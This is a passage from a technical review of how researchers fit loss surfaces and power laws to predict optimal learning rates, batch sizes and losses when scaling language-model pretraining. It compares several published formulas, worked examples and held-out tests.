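This point is a minimum only if c₂ is positive and 4c₂c₄ is greater than c₅². If the second condition fails, the surface is a saddle or a trough, and the formula returns a meaningless point without warning.

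### Joint and conditional optima

The pair (η*, B*) is the joint optimum, the best learning rate and batch size when both are free. The conditional optimum is the best learning rate at a batch size that someone has already fixed. It comes from the first of the two slope equations alone:

η*(B) = −(c₁ + c₅B) / (2c₂).

A developer needs the conditional optimum, the best learning rate for a given batch size, when memory limits or the need to keep every chip busy determine the batch size. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the OpenEuroLLM formula gives a jointly optimal batch size of about one million tokens, which can leave a large cluster underused.

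Another invented example shows what the distinction is worth. Let x and z count doublings of the learning rate and batch size from their joint optimum, and suppose the fitted surface is

L = 2.400 + 0.009x² − 0.009xz + 0.00525z².

If the hardware needs a batch four times the ideal, then z = 2 and the loss is 2.421 − 0.018x + 0.009x². The minimum loss is 2.412, at x = 1, which corresponds to doubling the learning rate. Keeping the jointly optimal learning rate would give 2.421, so retuning removes 0.009 of the 0.021 nats that the larger batch adds.

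A published best learning rate may be conditional on a fixed batch size or optimized jointly with it. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) held the batch at 524,288 tokens for nearly all of its runs, so its best rates are conditional on that batch size. Doubling the batch for a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised the best rate. Step Law gives the joint optimum. The conditional and joint optimal rates can move in opposite directions as training lengthens, so published formulas may disagree because they define the optimum differently.

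Fitting a separate parabola at each batch size, as Bjorck and colleagues did, also gives the conditional optimum. Ajroldi and colleagues preferred to slice the two-dimensional surface because some of their batch sizes had only three or four learning rates. The surface fit uses data from neighbouring batch sizes, but it has a single c₂, so it assumes that the loss is equally sensitive to the learning rate at every batch size.

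### Linear or logarithmic coordinates

The OpenEuroLLM surface is quadratic in η and B, while Bjorck and colleagues fitted a quadratic in log η. The choice makes little difference very close to the minimum, where a smooth loss surface is approximately quadratic in either coordinate, but it matters over the 16-fold range of learning rates that both studies started from. In the first invented example, fitting in η instead of log η moves the estimated minimum from 0.00112 to 0.00135, a larger shift than changing the last loss by 0.004 causes.

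There are several reasons to fit the loss against the logarithms of learning rate and batch size. Researchers space their grids by constant factors, so the points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, whereas on a linear axis the highest learning rate is far from the rest. When least squares fits a parabola to the five OpenEuroLLM learning rates in linear coordinates, the measured loss at the highest rate has a weight of 0.99 in the curve's value there. The curve therefore follows that measurement almost exactly, including its seed noise, which is largest at high learning rates. On a logarithmic axis the weight is 0.89 at both ends. A logarithmic fit also cannot return a negative learning rate or batch size. The best learning rate it gives for each batch size is a power law in the batch size, which suits the power laws that researchers fit next.

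Fitting a parabola in linear coordinates can also make sense. On a logarithmic axis, this parabola is steeper above the optimum than below it. Real losses can have this shape, because too high a learning rate can make training diverge, while too low a rate mostly slows it down. Bjorck and colleagues had to discard two runs at the highest rate because they diverged.

They also published a small test in which they trained a model with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates, with three seeds, and fitted the logarithmic parabola to each seed. The last column below shows the results of fitting a linear parabola to the same losses, for direct comparison.

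| Seed | Loss at 0.00015 | Loss at 0.0003 | Loss at 0.0006 | Minimum, logarithmic | Minimum, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9404 | 2.9199 | 2.9136 | 0.000581 | 0.000492 |
| 2 | 2.9412 | 2.9191 | 2.9124 | 0.000576 | 0.000491 |
| 3 | 2.9416 | 2.9208 | 2.9152 | 0.000547 | 0.000485 |

The logarithmic estimates vary by only 2.6% between seeds, and Bjorck and colleagues conclude that the error is a few percent. However, fitting in linear coordinates instead lowers the estimates by 11% to 15%, so the variation between seeds understates the uncertainty. In their main experiment, they tested more learning rates for the same model and token budget, and a logarithmic fit to those results put the optimum at about 0.000507. The three-point logarithmic estimates are 8% to 15% above that value and the linear ones are 3% to 4% below it, so the linear estimates were closer in this case.

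The trouble here is probably that all three seeds have their lowest loss at the highest rate tested, so no run on the far side of the minimum constrains the parabola's upward turn. In the main experiment, Bjorck and colleagues started with five rates spaced by factors of two, then twice added runs halfway between the best rate and its two neighbours. The resulting fits had an R² (the share of the variation in loss that the curve explains) of at least 0.995. The added runs near the minimum matter more than this high R², which is a weak check on the optimum because most of the variation comes from the runs high on the sides of the curve.

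Fitting in the logarithms of learning rate and batch size is the better default, mainly because of the grid spacing. Fitting in the raw values as well needs no extra training runs, and if the two minima differ by more than seed noise explains, the sweep needs more runs near the optimum.

### How stable the fitted optimum is

Ajroldi and colleagues tested their smoothing by repeating a sweep with four seeds, using a model with about 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimated optimum across seeds.

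| Estimate | Batch size (sequences) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best grid point | 48.0 ± 18.5 | 0.0020 ± 0 |
| Minimum of the fitted surface | 44.4 ± 6.6 | 0.0017 ± 0.00026 |

Smoothing reduced the spread in batch size by almost two thirds. The learning rate appears to become less stable, but the zero in the first row comes from the coarse grid. The neighbouring rates are 0.001 and 0.004, so the true optimum could shift considerably without changing which rate on the grid is best. In their separate estimate of seed noise, Ajroldi and colleagues report 0.001 as the best rate for the same model size and budget, so the best learning rate is less certain than a spread of zero would imply.

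Four seeds of one small model are limited evidence, and smoothing does not remove all of the noise. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 80 billion tokens, the best grid points depart from the trend seen at other token budgets and pull the fitted minima towards lower learning rates. Ajroldi and colleagues also treat the fitted optima as exact when they calculate uncertainty intervals for their later formulas. They acknowledge this simplification, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

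Repeating every setting is another way to deal with noise. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models that keep sensitive knowledge, such as virology, in removable modules. To choose settings for models of up to five billion parameters, they tuned only four small sizes, from 50 to 400 million. At each size they ran 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size with three seeds each, for a total of 144 runs across the four sizes. They then pooled the seeds and fitted a quadratic surface in log η and log B.

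The repeats measure the noise, so a misfit much larger than the scatter between seeds would show that the fitted surface has the wrong shape. But fitting six coefficients to 12 distinct settings leaves only six degrees of freedom for this test. Spreading the same 36 runs per size over more settings would have tested the shape more thoroughly. The minimum also depends on which text the loss is measured on. Roland and colleagues gave half the weight in their loss to four specialised domains that made up only 1% of the training text, so their optimum may differ from the one for ordinary text.

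They also plotted the range of each setting over which the predicted loss stays within 0.1% of its minimum, which is a useful way to report flatness. In the first invented example, that range is about 0.0008 to 0.0016, a factor of two. The range shows how much the setting can vary with little effect on one model's predicted loss, and is not a confidence interval for the optimum.

Different formulas fitted to the same runs can give different optimal settings, and a good fit to the loss is weak evidence that a formula has found the optimum. Wang and colleagues fitted four formulas for the extra loss from imperfect settings to the sweeps of their two baseline architectures, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Each formula covered all the model sizes and budgets of an architecture at once. One was quadratic in the logarithms, and two used cosh-shaped curves, which rise faster than a parabola far from the minimum.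 For Qwen3.5, these three had average loss errors of 0.25% to 0.28%, but their predicted learning rates differed from the best measured ones by 34%, 35% and 50% on average. The two cosh formulas differed only in how the best learning rate grows with batch size. One fixed the exponent at 0.5, and the other fitted it to the data, which gave 0.77 and the 50% error. For OLMo3 the fitted exponent was 0.51, and all three formulas missed the best learning rate by about 23%.

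Wang and colleagues then fitted a separate quadratic in log η and log B at each pair of model size and budget. They kept a fit only if the runs could determine all six coefficients, the surface curved upward in every direction and its minimum lay strictly inside the region covered by the tested points. For Qwen3.5, 24 of 27 pairs passed these checks, and for OLMo3, 25 of 27 did. Power laws fitted to the remaining minima were off by 11.3% in learning rate for Qwen3.5 and 5.4% for OLMo3. The shared cosh formula was off by 16.6% and 12.5% on the same minima. This comparison is biased towards the power laws because they were fitted to the minima used to test them.

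The shared formula's learning rates were off by 35% for Qwen3.5 and 23% for OLMo3 when measured against the best grid points, about twice the error against the fitted minima. Some of the difference may come from leaving out the few pairs whose fits failed the checks, but much of the apparent error probably comes from the grid points themselves.

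## Predicting the best learning rate and batch size at larger scales

Planners have to predict the best learning rate and batch size for models that are too large to sweep. They usually find the optima at several small scales, taking either the best grid points or the minima of smoothed loss surfaces, then fit power laws to these optima and extrapolate to the target scale.

### Fitting the power laws

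The assumed form for the learning rate is

η* = c·N^a·D^b,

and taking logarithms makes it linear:

log η* = log c + a·log N + b·log D.

Each pair of model size and token budget gives one data point, and ordinary least squares finds the three coefficients. A second regression fits the best batch size B* in the same way. Because the regressions use logarithms, predicting twice the correct value counts as much as predicting half of it. Li and colleagues repeated their fit on 1,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data points with replacement) and averaged the coefficients.

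*Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, by the blogger lucaslingle, is a small public example that is easy to check by hand. It sweeps five model sizes, from 46 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Each size has three token budgets, each double the one before, and every budget has 42 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The best batch size was on average 0.6 doublings above the smallest one tested (65,536 tokens) at the shortest budgets and 1.2 doublings above it at the longest. The batch size therefore grew by 0.6 doublings over two doublings of data, which gives an exponent of 0.3 in D. The full regression gives exponents of 0.30 in D and −0.09 in N for the batch size, and 0.10 in D and −0.59 in N for the learning rate.

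The fitted exponent of batch size in D is probably too low. In seven of the 15 cases, including all six for the two largest models, the best batch size was the smallest one tested, so the true optimum may be lower. The best batch size in those seven cases hardly changes with D, which pulls the slope towards zero. Rerunning the regression on the other eight gives exponents of 0.47 in D and −0.05 in N. This is weak evidence, because the eight cases were selected by their outcome, but 0.47 is in line with the larger sweeps.

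### The published formulas

The table lists the main published formulas, with batch sizes in tokens unless marked otherwise. AdamW, the standard optimizer, scales the update of each parameter separately. Muon instead treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across its directions.

| Formula | Best peak learning rate | Best batch size | Optimizer and schedule |
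|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 0.3188·C^(−0.125) | 0.292·C^0.327 | AdamW, stepped decay |
| Porian and colleagues | 3.7·N^(−0.36) | 0.758·N^0.703 | AdamW, cosine |
| Step Law | 1.79·N^(−0.713)·D^0.307 | 0.58·D^0.571 | AdamW, cosine |
| *Power Lines* | none | 0.0306·D^0.383 sequences | AdamW |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.371·N^(−0.417)·D^0.086 | 0.406·N^0.145·D^0.460 | AdamW, warmup-stable-decay |
| ArchSpace, Qwen3.5 | 421·F^(−0.408)·D^(−0.152) | 36.8·F^(−0.047)·D^0.485 | mostly Muon, warmup-stable-decay |
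| ArchSpace, OLMo3 | 269·F^(−0.389)·D^(−0.154) | 47.3·F^(−0.036)·D^0.457 | mostly Muon, warmup-stable-decay |

The first two formulas have a single input because model size and data grew together in the runs used to fit them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fitted its 2024 formulas to compute-optimal models, so only the compute C varies. Porian and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter. Neither formula can predict what happens when a developer trains the same model on ten times as much text.

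The constants are easy to misuse because their units differ. Ajroldi and colleagues list the constant for Porian and colleagues as 0.00037, while Li and colleagues list it as 0.7576. Both are right, because the values differ by a factor of 2,048, the number of tokens in a sequence. The published OpenEuroLLM constant is 0.000099, which the table multiplies by the sequence length of 4,096 tokens. Even after this conversion, the formula gives a best batch of 1.0 million tokens for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, whereas the text of the OpenEuroLLM paper gives about 1.6 million.

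Whether the parameter count includes the vocabulary table matters mainly for small models. In Step Law, N counts only the parameters in the layers. Step Law's largest model has 16 layers of 67.1 million parameters each, which gives the published 1.07 billion without the embedding or output layer. The OpenEuroLLM count includes the shared vocabulary table, which holds 19 million of the smallest model's 47.6 million parameters. Using the total in Step Law instead of the layer count would lower the predicted learning rate by about 31% for that model and about 4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

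One sentence in the Step Law paper also contradicts its formula. Li and colleagues write that the best learning rate rises with model size for a given amount of data, but their exponent of −0.713 means it falls, as in every other formula here.

Most of these formulas leave out weight decay, λ. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so after 1/(ηλ) steps an old update has faded to about 37% of its original size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express this timescale as a fraction of the whole run:

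τ = B/(ηλD).

With η = 0.0008, λ = 0.1, a batch of 600,000 tokens and 34 billion tokens of data, updates fade over 12,500 steps of a run of about 57,000. The ratio of the two, τ, is 0.22. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best τ follows a power law in tokens per parameter, so the power law gives the best λ once the other settings are known. At a given N and D, the best λ grows in proportion to the batch size.

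The Step Law sweeps, the ArchSpace sweeps and the blog post all held the weight decay λ at 0.1. With λ fixed, the learning rate controls both the size of each step and how quickly old updates fade. The best rate is a compromise between the two, and would probably change if λ were also tuned.

### What optimization theory predicts

The exponents in D can also be derived without any training runs. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, worked from mathematical bounds on how far an optimizer like Muon remains from a point where the gradient vanishes. As Wang and colleagues present it, the resulting quantity to minimise is

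Q = a₁B/(Dη) + a₂/√B + a₃η,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are positive constants for a given model. The first term measures unfinished training. As D/B is the number of steps, it shrinks with more steps or larger ones. The second term is the noise in the gradient, which a larger batch reduces. The third is the error from taking large steps.

For a fixed batch size, the first and third terms pull the learning rate in opposite directions. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

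η = √(a₁B/(a₃D)).

The best rate therefore grows with the square root of the batch and falls with the square root of the data. Substituting it back leaves 2√(a₁a₃B/D) + a₂/√B. The first part of this expression rises with B and the second falls, and the minimum is at

B* = a₂√D / (2√(a₁a₃)).

The best batch size grows with dataset size D as D^0.5. Substituting this into the formula for η gives a learning rate proportional to √(D^0.5/D) = D^(−0.25). With twice as much data, the batch size and the number of steps should each grow by 41%, and the learning rate should fall by 16%.

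This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, a fixed model and a run long enough for the effects of initialization to fade. It therefore does not cover changes in N, and Q is only a proxy for the loss. Still, it explains why studies with different optimizers, schedules and text could find similar exponents. Those choices would change the three constants, which affect only the factor in front of √D in B*.

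### Why the batch exponents agree and the learning-rate exponents do not

For a fixed model, the fitted batch-size exponents in D from Step Law, OpenEuroLLM and ArchSpace range from 0.46 to 0.57, close to the theoretical 0.5, while the *Power Lines* exponent is lower, at 0.38. The corresponding learning-rate exponents range from −0.15 to +0.31. With ten times as much data, the predicted learning rate for the same model doubles under Step Law but falls by 30% under the ArchSpace formulas.

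Much of the conflict disappears when the batch size is held fixed. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the conditional optimum from their smoothed surfaces. They measured the logarithms from their averages, and near those averages the fit is roughly

η* ∝ B^0.80·N^(−0.53)·D^(−0.24).

When the batch size B is tuned too, its best value grows with the amount of data D as D^0.46. The best learning rate scales as B^0.80, so this adds 0.80 × 0.46 = 0.37 to its exponent in D. Combined with the exponent of −0.24 at fixed B, this gives +0.13, close to the fitted joint exponent of +0.09. For model size N, the same calculation gives −0.53 + 0.80 × 0.145 = −0.41, against a fitted −0.42. The joint exponent in D is a small difference between two larger effects, so a modest change in either can reverse its sign.

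| Source | Batch size | Learning rate, batch tuned too | Learning rate, batch fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| ArchSpace, Qwen3.5 | 0.49 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| ArchSpace, OLMo3 | 0.46 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.46 | +0.09 | −0.24 |
| Step Law | 0.57 | +0.31 | not fitted |
| Bjorck and colleagues | fixed in advance | not fitted | −0.32 |

All the entries in the last column are negative, so at a fixed batch size the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. The ArchSpace entries in that column depend on an assumption, because Wang and colleagues fixed the slope of the learning rate in the batch size at the theoretical 0.5. Applying a slope of 0.5 to Step Law gives a fixed-batch exponent of about +0.02, and applying the OpenEuroLLM slope of 0.80 gives −0.15, so Step Law is the outlier with either slope.

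The batch exponent is steadier because it depends less on the learning rate. When Ajroldi and colleagues held the learning rate fixed and fitted the best batch size, the exponent in D was 0.42, compared with 0.46 when they tuned both. They found that D has less effect on the best learning rate at large batch sizes. They suggest this is because a large batch leaves few steps even in a long run, so training still needs large updates.

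When the sweep covers only a narrow range of N or D, the regression can also misattribute an effect of one to the other. The layer counts in the Step Law grid span only a factor of five, so if the best grid point at one end of that range is off by a single step of √2, the exponent in N can shift by about 0.2, and the exponent in D may shift to compensate. The sum of the two exponents is better determined, and it is usually what a planner needs because it describes what happens when a model and its data grow together.

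The AdamW formulas agree more closely on the learning rate when compared at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Wang and colleagues found that, at 20 tokens per parameter, the learning rate scales with model size N to the power −0.33 for OpenEuroLLM, −0.36 for Porian and colleagues and −0.41 for Step Law. The DeepSeek formula gives −0.25 at constant tokens per parameter, because compute then grows as N². The ArchSpace exponents are steeper, at −0.55 and −0.53. The batch size exponents vary more, from 0.42 for ArchSpace to 0.70 for Porian and colleagues, because the studies disagree about whether the best batch size depends on N for a given amount of data. Step Law and *Power Lines* find no dependence, OpenEuroLLM a weak positive one and ArchSpace a slight negative one.

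The steeper ArchSpace exponents may come from Muon, but the sweep cannot isolate its effect. Both architectures also mix two types of attention layer. Wang and colleagues tested lower learning rates on deeper models, as earlier formulas predicted, with rates from 0.002 to 0.01 for eight layers and from 0.0005 to 0.002 for 24 or 28 layers. In eight of the 27 Qwen3.5 groups, the best rate was the highest one tested, so some of the fitted decline may come from the range of rates tested.

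### A worked case: 1.7 billion parameters and 34 billion tokens

The formulas can be compared directly on one planned run with 20 tokens per parameter. For Step Law,

η* = 1.79 × (1.7 × 10^9)^(−0.713) × (3.4 × 10^10)^0.307 ≈ 0.00080,

and B* = 0.58 × (3.4 × 10^10)^0.571 ≈ 598,000 tokens. The OpenEuroLLM formula gives 151 sequences, or 618,000 tokens, and a learning rate of 0.00043. The ArchSpace formulas need F, which is about 1.2 × 10^10 operations per token for either architecture at this size.

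The two columns on the right of the table make the learning rates comparable. The first converts each rate to a batch of 600,000 tokens using the square-root rule from the theory. The second multiplies the result by the schedule's average learning rate as a fraction of its peak. This average is about half for a cosine schedule, about 90% for the OpenEuroLLM schedule and about 88% for the ArchSpace schedule. It is 84% for DeepSeek's schedule, which drops to 31.6% of the peak after 80% of the tokens and to 10% after 90%.

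| Formula | Best batch (tokens) | Peak learning rate | Peak at 600,000 tokens | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 1.53 million | 0.00086 | 0.00054 | 0.00045 |
| Porian and colleagues | 2.34 million | 0.00176 | 0.00089 | 0.00045 |
| Step Law | 0.60 million | 0.00080 | 0.00080 | 0.00040 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.62 million | 0.00043 | 0.00042 | 0.00038 |
| ArchSpace, Qwen3.5 | 1.59 million | 0.00083 | 0.00051 | 0.00045 |
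| ArchSpace, OLMo3 | 1.33 million | 0.00078 | 0.00052 | 0.00046 |

The published peak learning rates differ by a factor of four. Adjusted to a common batch size, they differ by a factor of about two, and the learning rates averaged over the run differ by only about 20%. Adjusting with the OpenEuroLLM slope of 0.80 instead of 0.5 still leaves the averages within 36% of each other. Porian and colleagues have the highest peak rate mainly because their batch is the largest. Step Law has nearly twice the OpenEuroLLM peak rate at almost the same batch size, mainly because a cosine schedule spends less time near its peak.

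The agreement may be partly luck. It covers only one combination of N and D, with a model near or beyond the largest ones fitted in the Step Law, OpenEuroLLM and ArchSpace sweeps, and the theory doesn't imply that the average rate is the right quantity to match. The comparison with ArchSpace also works only because Wang and colleagues rescale Muon's updates to about the size of AdamW's, since the two optimizers' learning rates would otherwise be in different units.

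*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex on a mixture-of-experts language model, uses a similar conversion to compare its learning rate with the formula published for the AI company Poolside's Laguna model. Both use Muon, but Laguna has a warmup-stable-decay schedule and Yandex a linear one, so Yandex doubled the Laguna rate. The ratio of the two schedule averages would suggest a factor of about 1.8. Yandex warns that doubling is not a general rule.

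The predicted batch sizes are harder to reconcile, ranging from 0.6 to 2.3 million tokens. The *Power Lines* formula gives 331, which must be a number of sequences. That is 0.68 million tokens at 2,048 tokens per sequence, and twice as much at 4,096. Combining one formula's learning rate with another's batch size can give badly wrong settings. For example, the learning rate from Porian and colleagues, 0.00176, is about twice what their own formula implies for the Step Law batch size. It is safer to take both settings from one formula whose training recipe matches the planned run. If the batch size has to change, the square-root rule gives a reasonable starting point for the learning rate.

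### How the predictions have fared

The cleanest test used OpenEuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was not used in the fits. Ajroldi and colleagues compared the predicted joint optima with that model's own sweeps. Against the best grid points, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Against the minima of the smoothed surfaces, it was 28% and 10%, and every observed optimum fell within its 95% prediction interval.

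Some of the error against grid points comes from the coarse grid. With values a factor of two apart, even a perfect formula would miss the best grid point by about 17% on average. The batch-size error is only slightly higher, at 22%. The learning-rate error is about twice as large, which is consistent with the regressions explaining 94% of the variance in the best batch sizes but only 79% in the best learning rates. The held-out model is just 1.7 times the size of the largest fitted one, so this test covers a short extrapolation.

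The ArchSpace formulas had similar errors, even though they were tested on the same sweeps they were derived from. Besides the learning-rate errors of 35% and 23% given earlier, Wang and colleagues report batch-size errors of 21.4% for Qwen3.5 and 26.7% for OLMo3 against the best measured settings. Errors of this size raise the loss only slightly. Based on the curvature that Wang and colleagues fitted for Qwen3.5, a learning rate 37% too high in the worked case would add about 0.001 nats to the loss, less than the seed noise in the small OpenEuroLLM models.

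Li and colleagues tested the predictions on a held-out case, a model of one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, for which they ran 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The settings predicted by Step Law gave a loss 0.09% above that of the best run. The loss was 0.37% above the best with the settings from Porian and colleagues, and 0.93% above it with those from DeepSeek. At a loss of about 2.3 nats, the DeepSeek gap is about 0.02 nats, roughly a quarter of the gain from doubling the parameters in the one-billion-parameter example at the start.

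This comparison favoured Step Law because all the runs used the cosine schedule to which Li and colleagues had fitted their formula. The DeepSeek formula was fitted to a schedule that stays near its peak for longer, so it should give a lower learning rate, and at that scale it gives about half the Step Law rate. The sweep also included models of that size and budgets of that length, so the held-back point is a corner of the grid rather than a larger scale.

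Step Law also worked well for other kinds of model and text. In 16 sweeps of mixture-of-experts models with about 2.15 billion parameters, of which 9% to 58% were active for any token, its predicted learning rate and batch size gave a loss within 0.5% of the lowest. On three other mixtures of training text, including one with 57% code, the loss was within 0.25% of the lowest.

The predictions were further off for a longer run. Wang and colleagues used their formulas to choose settings for a Qwen3.5 model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on about 150 billion tokens. That is about 130 tokens per parameter, far beyond the sweep's range for models of that size. At a batch size of about 4 million tokens, the formula predicted a best learning rate of 0.0008. The actual best rate was 0.003, which is 3.6 times higher. Training at the predicted rate gave a loss 0.024 nats higher than training at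 the best rate, a difference of about 1%.

One possible explanation is warmup, which took 8.4 billion tokens in the long run and only 34 million in the sweep. A longer warmup may allow a higher peak learning rate. The grid may also have skewed the fit. At the largest budget in the sweep, the best rate for this model was 0.002, the highest tested, while the formula gives about 0.0011. Step Law, which has a positive exponent in D, gives about 0.0028 after the square-root adjustment for batch size. That is close to the best measured rate, but Step Law assumes AdamW and a cosine schedule, so the match may be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues recommend using the predicted settings only to centre a new search. Their own search for the long run and a later stage with longer context used about 11 times as much compute as one run of both stages, which is impractical for a final model.

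The same approach can be adapted to models that have already been trained. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) estimate how much compute it would have taken to reach the existing model's loss on the new text from scratch. They add that to the compute of the planned run and use the total to predict the best settings from formulas fitted to models of 100 and 500 million parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predicted learning rate was 0.00005. It gave the best average benchmark score of the rates they tried, 51.3, compared with 51.0 at 0.00003 and 47.6 at 0.0005. The sweeps on the smaller models included no rate below 0.0001, so this prediction extrapolated in learning rate as well as model size.

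The loss used to define the optimum can matter as much as the functional form. Yandex swept models of about 5 and 10 billion total parameters to set the learning rate for its final model, which has 80 billion total parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The prediction depended strongly on both the functional form and the validation text. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, the predicted learning rate was 0.00051 with held-out documents from the training data, and 0.00082 when averaged over several other validation sets, with a standard deviation of 0.00021.

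Yandex changed the validation sets after testing the first prediction directly. It trained one model on 2 trillion tokens with the predicted batch of 16 million tokens, and another with half that batch and a learning rate lower by a factor of √2. The smaller batch should not have helped if the prediction was right, but it raised the mean benchmark score by 0.46 percentage points. Scores rose significantly on ten benchmarks, fell significantly on one and did not change significantly on 48. About three of 59 such tests would come out significant by chance, so the gain is probably real but small. Step Law predicts a best batch of about 6 million tokens for this amount of data, which is closer to the smaller batch, though 2 trillion tokens is 20 times more data than Li and colleagues used.

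By Yandex's measure, ranking models by loss on held-out training documents agreed with ranking them by benchmark scores only 42% of the time. Rankings by loss on benchmark material, selected web pages and selected code agreed 87% to 94% of the time. These higher figures are partly circular, because Yandex chose some of the new sets for their agreement with benchmarks. The results still show that a formula can find the minimum of a loss that poorly tracks benchmark performance. After 2 trillion tokens, the settings from the revised predictions raised the average score by 0.5 points over the baseline settings, with mathematics up 3.3 points and programming down 1.3.

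A predicted learning rate can also be too high for a large model to train stably. In a preliminary run at the predicted rate, Yandex saw the outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers grow rapidly and then the loss spike sharply, which had not happened in its smaller models. A model with fewer layers but the full width reproduced the failure, so Yandex could test remedies with less compute. Yandex kept the predicted rate and added a penalty on large outputs from the mixture-of-experts layers, which made training stable without lowering benchmark scores.

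## Choosing a formula for the loss at the best settings

Once the sweep has produced a lowest loss for each pair of model size N and token count D, the next step is to fit a formula L*(N, D) to those losses. The formula has to fall as either N or D grows, but if only one grows, it has to level off at a limit that depends on the other. The loss approaches the irreducible loss E only when both N and D grow.

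The additive form and several alternatives meet all of these requirements. They differ in how much the gain from more data depends on model size.

### What the additive form assumes

Call the model term x = a_N·N^(−α) and the data term y = a_D·D^(−β), so that the additive form is L* = E + x + y. Raising the token count from D₁ to D₂ lowers the loss by

a_D·(D₁^(−β) − D₂^(−β)).

This expression does not contain N, so under the additive form, a given increase in data lowers the loss of small and large models by the same number of nats.

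The ArchSpace losses do not fit the additive form, in which the gain from more data does not depend on model size. When Wang and colleagues raised the data for a 93-million-parameter model from 4.4 to 14.8 billion tokens, its best loss fell by 0.107, from 3.318 to 3.212. For a model with 1.21 billion parameters, going from 3.6 to 12.0 billion tokens lowered the best loss by 0.183, from 2.895 to 2.713. The data grew by about the same factor in both cases. The larger model started from slightly less data, but with β near 0.3 the additive form predicts that this would raise its gain only to about 0.113.

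Ajroldi and colleagues found the same problem in their OpenEuroLLM fit. The additive form fitted well at intermediate sizes and budgets but poorly at the extremes. The residuals (measured loss minus predicted loss) rose with D for small models and fell with D for large ones, so small models gained less from extra text than the formula predicted, and large models gained more.

A single data term captures only the average gain from more data across the fitted model sizes, so the errors are largest at the corners of the grid. The predicted loss is too low for a small model trained on a lot of text or a large model trained on little, and too high when N and D are both small or both large. The error when both are large matters most, because a planned run usually has more parameters and more data than any run in the sweep.

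Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Skaling* without first choosing a formula. They used the largest public grid, with 404 runs spanning 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters (N) and 1 to 512 billion tokens (D). At each point they fitted a local polynomial to the neighbouring losses and estimated how the slope in N changes with D. This quantity is zero for any law that adds a function of N to a function of D. The estimates were nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means model size and data reinforce each other. The effect is easy to miss because the slope in N depends about ten times more strongly on N than on D.

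### The coupled form

The coupled form, which Videau and colleagues call Skaling, raises the sum of the two terms to a power:

L* = E + (x + y)^k.

This formula has six coefficients, one more than the additive form, and is identical to that form when k = 1. When k is between 0 and 1, the same reduction in x + y lowers the loss more if x + y is already small, so more data helps a large model more than a small one.

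Suppose k = 0.41 and extra text lowers y from 0.5 to 0.25. The table compares a small model, with x = 2, and a larger one, with x = 0.5. If α is 0.49, the OpenEuroLLM estimate, the larger model has about 17 times as many parameters.

| | Small model, x = 2 | Larger model, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (x + y)^0.41 with y = 0.5 | 1.456 | 1.000 |
| (x + y)^0.41 with y = 0.25 | 1.394 | 0.889 |
| Fall in loss, coupled form | 0.06 | 0.11 |
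| Fall in loss, additive form | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The absolute gains in the last two rows are not comparable, because a real fit of each form would have its own coefficients. The important difference is that the coupled gain nearly doubles from the small model to the larger one, while the additive gain stays the same.

The idea is older than the additive form. Alongside their separate laws for N and D, Kaplan and colleagues gave a joint formula in 2020:

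L = ((N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D)^(α_D).

This formula also has an outer exponent, but it has no floor, and a single exponent, α_D, controls both the coupling and the rate at which more data lowers the loss. The coupled form adds a floor and gives the two effects separate exponents.

Five sweeps that differ in optimizer, schedule and training text give similar values of k. Videau and colleagues obtained 0.41 on the large public grid and 0.31 on their own grid of 134 runs. The OpenEuroLLM fit gave 0.41, and the ArchSpace fits gave 0.51 for Qwen3.5 and 0.40 for OLMo3.

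Poor tuning is unlikely to be the main cause of the coupling. Videau and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size on their own grid with a refitted version of Step Law, which could be least accurate for lopsided runs and so bend the loss surface in the corners. However, the OpenEuroLLM and ArchSpace sweeps searched for the best settings separately at each pair of N and D, and their values of k fall in about the same range.

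The coupling is weaker elsewhere. On the runs behind the 2022 law, k is 0.77, and on a grid of models trained on code it is 0.77 to 0.90, depending on which runs are fitted. Videau and colleagues suggest that the 2022 training recipe, which used rules of thumb for the settings, may have hidden some of the coupling. That cannot explain the weaker coupling in the code models, whose settings also came from Step Law, so the kind of training text probably matters too. With k this close to 1, the two forms predict almost the same losses.

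### Why not add a product term?

A more obvious way to include an interaction is to keep the additive form and append a term that depends on both inputs:

L* = E + x + y + G·N^(−μ)·D^(−ν).

The formula's interaction has the same sign as G, and the measured interaction is negative, so G must be negative. The extra term then lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, so its contribution to the loss rises with N. On the large public grid, μ would have to be about 0.1, well below α, so this upward effect fades more slowly than the gain from the model term. For a large enough model with little enough data, the upward effect is larger than the gain, and the formula predicts that adding parameters increases the loss.

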